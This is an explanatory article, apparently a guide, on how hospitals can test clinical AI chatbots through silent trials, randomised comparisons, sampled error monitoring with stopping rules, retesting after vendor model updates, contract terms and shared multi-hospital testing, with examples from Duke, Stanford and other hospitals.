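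A chatbot is harder to test this way because it does nothing until someone asks a question. A hospital can ask clinicians on a few wards to write down each question before they look up the answer. The chatbot then answers the same question in the background, and a reviewer who doesn't know which answer came from the chatbot compares both with the record. At 20 questions a working day, the hospital would collect 385 questions in about four weeks. It would also learn how often clinicians get the answer wrong without the chatbot, which few published studies report.

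The live trial can expose faults that tests on stored cases do not, such as a missing data feed or slow replies. Scout's median response time was 40 seconds, but one task in ten took more than two and a half minutes, which may be too long for an emergency department.

The team also needs a rule for when to tell the treating doctor what the chatbot said during the silent trial. If the chatbot identifies an allergy that the doctor has missed, the reviewer has to tell the doctor, so someone must read the answers promptly.

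Hospitals will have to write much of the plan themselves. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found silent trials are run in widely different ways and lack clear guidelines. In the NHS, the results can also help meet a legal requirement. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how findings from a hidden run of an X-ray tool went into the safety case required under DCB0160.

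### Give it to some clinicians and not others

A silent trial cannot show whether clinicians notice the chatbot's mistakes. To find out, the hospital has to let some clinicians use the chatbot and compare their work with that of colleagues who don't.

Duke ran a small trial of this kind with 20 staff from seven specialties. Each completed ten tasks from real patients' charts, five with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order. Tasks took an average of 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it. Senior physicians then graded the work without knowing which tasks had been done with Scout. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a drop in quality of no more than half a point on a 0-to-10 scale. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61), and completeness was 0.84 points higher. This is good evidence that Scout saves time on such tasks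 without making the work worse, although the people who built it ran the trial.

A hospital can also run the comparison during ordinary work. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a trial that randomises 284 outpatient physicians to Epic's summary tool or usual care for 90 days before the tool goes to everyone. Randomising matters because volunteers are rarely typical users. For example, the first 213 people in Scout's limited launch had all worked with the innovation institute before.

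A hospital has to choose its measures carefully. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a pilot on 100 admissions in which residents edited AI-written summaries less than physician-written ones, but senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts. Counting only edits would have made the tool look like an improvement.

Duke also spent four months on a security review before wider release. Testers could not extract one patient's data while using another's record, but they found that Duke needed audit logs that someone else could verify.

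### Decide in advance when to stop

After the wider release, the hospital cannot rely on users to report errors. About 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback, Duke's users rated 4% of early answers, and feedback at the Brussels hospital fell as use grew. Checking a random sample of answers is a much better way to track errors.

For example, reviewers could check 50 answers a week for errors that could affect care. If the hospital had accepted an error rate of 2% at launch, it might pause the chatbot whenever a week's sample contained four or more such errors.

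| True rate of such errors | Chance that the rule stops the chatbot in a given week |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% |
| 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 75% |

This rule would cause about one false alarm a year and would usually catch a fivefold increase within two weeks. But it would take about seven weeks on average to catch a doubling, so the hospital should also look at the total over several months. A severe error needs its own rule, such as a same-day investigation.

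Software can help choose which answers to review. In Duke's manual check, all 170 claims that the software had passed were supported. Reviewers could therefore concentrate on the flagged claims, but should still check some that passed, since Duke's check covered only five patients.

Stanford also regularly extracts data again for some patients from earlier tests and compares it with the original copy. This can reveal a broken data connection even if the model has not changed. Few hospitals have published what they do when monitoring finds a problem. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

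### Test again when the model changes

Shah and colleagues rerun the saved test set for each of Stanford's automated tasks whenever a vendor updates or withdraws the model behind that task. A hospital should use a fixed set like this to detect changes in the product, and a fresh sample of recent cases to check whether it works with current drugs, templates and patients.

The hospital should also count the answers that changed, and to interpret that count it has to know how much they vary without an update. When clinicians regenerated IP Insights summaries, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. The hospital should therefore run the old version twice on the fixed set before the update. Here is an invented example with 400 cases, in which the old version first answered 360 correctly:

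| Compared with the first run | Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, second run | 7 | 8 | 361 |
| New version | 16 | 24 | 368 |

The update changed 40 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, compared with 15 such changes from ordinary variation, so the new version clearly behaves differently. Its net gain of eight correct answers could easily be due to chance. Reviewers should first read the 16 answers that became wrong, and the hospital should delay the update if any of them is a severe error.

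A change of settings can matter as much as a new model. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced Scout's option to search a patient's entire record with a two-year window. The change was reasonable because searching the whole record cost much more, but with the shorter window Scout could miss an allergic reaction from three years ago. A hospital that retested only after model updates would not catch this problem.

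### Put the tests into the contract

A hospital can only do all this if the vendor cooperates, and it has the most power to insist on that before it signs.

| Term | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes | At least 30 days' warning of a new model, new built-in instructions or a change in what the software retrieves, except for urgent security fixes |
| Version locking | The right to stay on the tested version until retesting is finished, and to go back to it if the new one fails |
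| Access to logs | Every question, answer, source and version number, in a form that the hospital can search and keep |
| Publication | The right to publish test results, with time for the vendor to correct factual mistakes but no veto |
| Exit | A short first term, the right to leave if the product fails an agreed test, and export of logs and saved prompts |

A vendor can reasonably refuse to maintain an old version forever, since the company behind the underlying model may withdraw that model. The hospital should then ask for a period in which both the old and new versions are available. Publishing test results also helps other buyers. For example, the IP Insights preprint shows any hospital with the same Epic feature what to check.

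A chatbot project in Southeast Asia failed, and good terms with the vendor would not have prevented it. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, by Yeow, Cleland and colleagues, follows a government hospital with about 2,000 beds that bought a chatbot for looking up rosters, drug information and guidelines. In an emergency department pilot, the chatbot cut the time to find who was on duty from two or three minutes to 5–10 seconds. The hospital then launched it more widely in December 2023, with 1,000 licences for about 6,000 staff.

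At first, the licences went mainly to senior physicians, who could already find the information on their office computers. Use rose about fourfold after the project team gave licences to residents and nurses. The agency that ran the hospital's IT then required approval for every data upload, which delayed updates. In mid-2024 the hospital moved its rosters to a new app that could not connect to the chatbot, so the chatbot lost its most popular content. The hospital shut the chatbot down in February 2025.

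Most of these problems came from the hospital's own systems and rules, and a longer accuracy test would not have found them. Before signing, a buyer should ask its IT department which data sources the department plans to replace during the contract, and who will approve and update the chatbot's information. The hospital was right to commit to only 1,000 licences for the first year, because it could then review the costs and leave before doubling the number of licences.

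### What small hospitals cannot do alone

A small hospital can write down the intended use and check 50 answers, but the full test set would be harder. If each reference answer took ten minutes, about as long as Duke's staff needed for a task with the record alone, one clinician would need 64 hours for 385 cases, and checking by a second clinician would add to that. The hospital would also need engineers for the silent trial and would have to repeat some of the work after each update.

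UChicago Medicine uses a quicker method for ChatUCM, its internal chatbot, which answers questions on subjects such as infection control policy. According to *Evaluating UCM's Internal Chatbot*, at least two people test each question, the pass mark is 75%, and staff repeat the process after a major model update. That may be enough for a policy chatbot whose answers staff can easily look up, but it is too lenient for questions about patients. A chatbot that is right only 60% of the time would reach 75% on a 20-question test about one time in eight.

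Hospitals that use the same product could share the testing. If ten hospitals each tested 60 cases and found no severe errors, together they could rule out a rate above about 1 in 200, which none could do with only its own 60 cases. Each hospital could use the same scoring rules and share only its counts, so patient records would not have to leave any hospital. The hospitals could also jointly write difficult cases about invented patients, retest the product once for everyone after each update, and negotiate with the vendor as a group.

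But a pooled result can hide a local fault. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time at nine hospitals and only 50% at the tenth, where a data connection is broken, the pooled figure is still 86%. So each hospital has to test some cases on its own installation. Fifty cases would be enough to detect a failure that large, and a small hospital could review them in a day or two.
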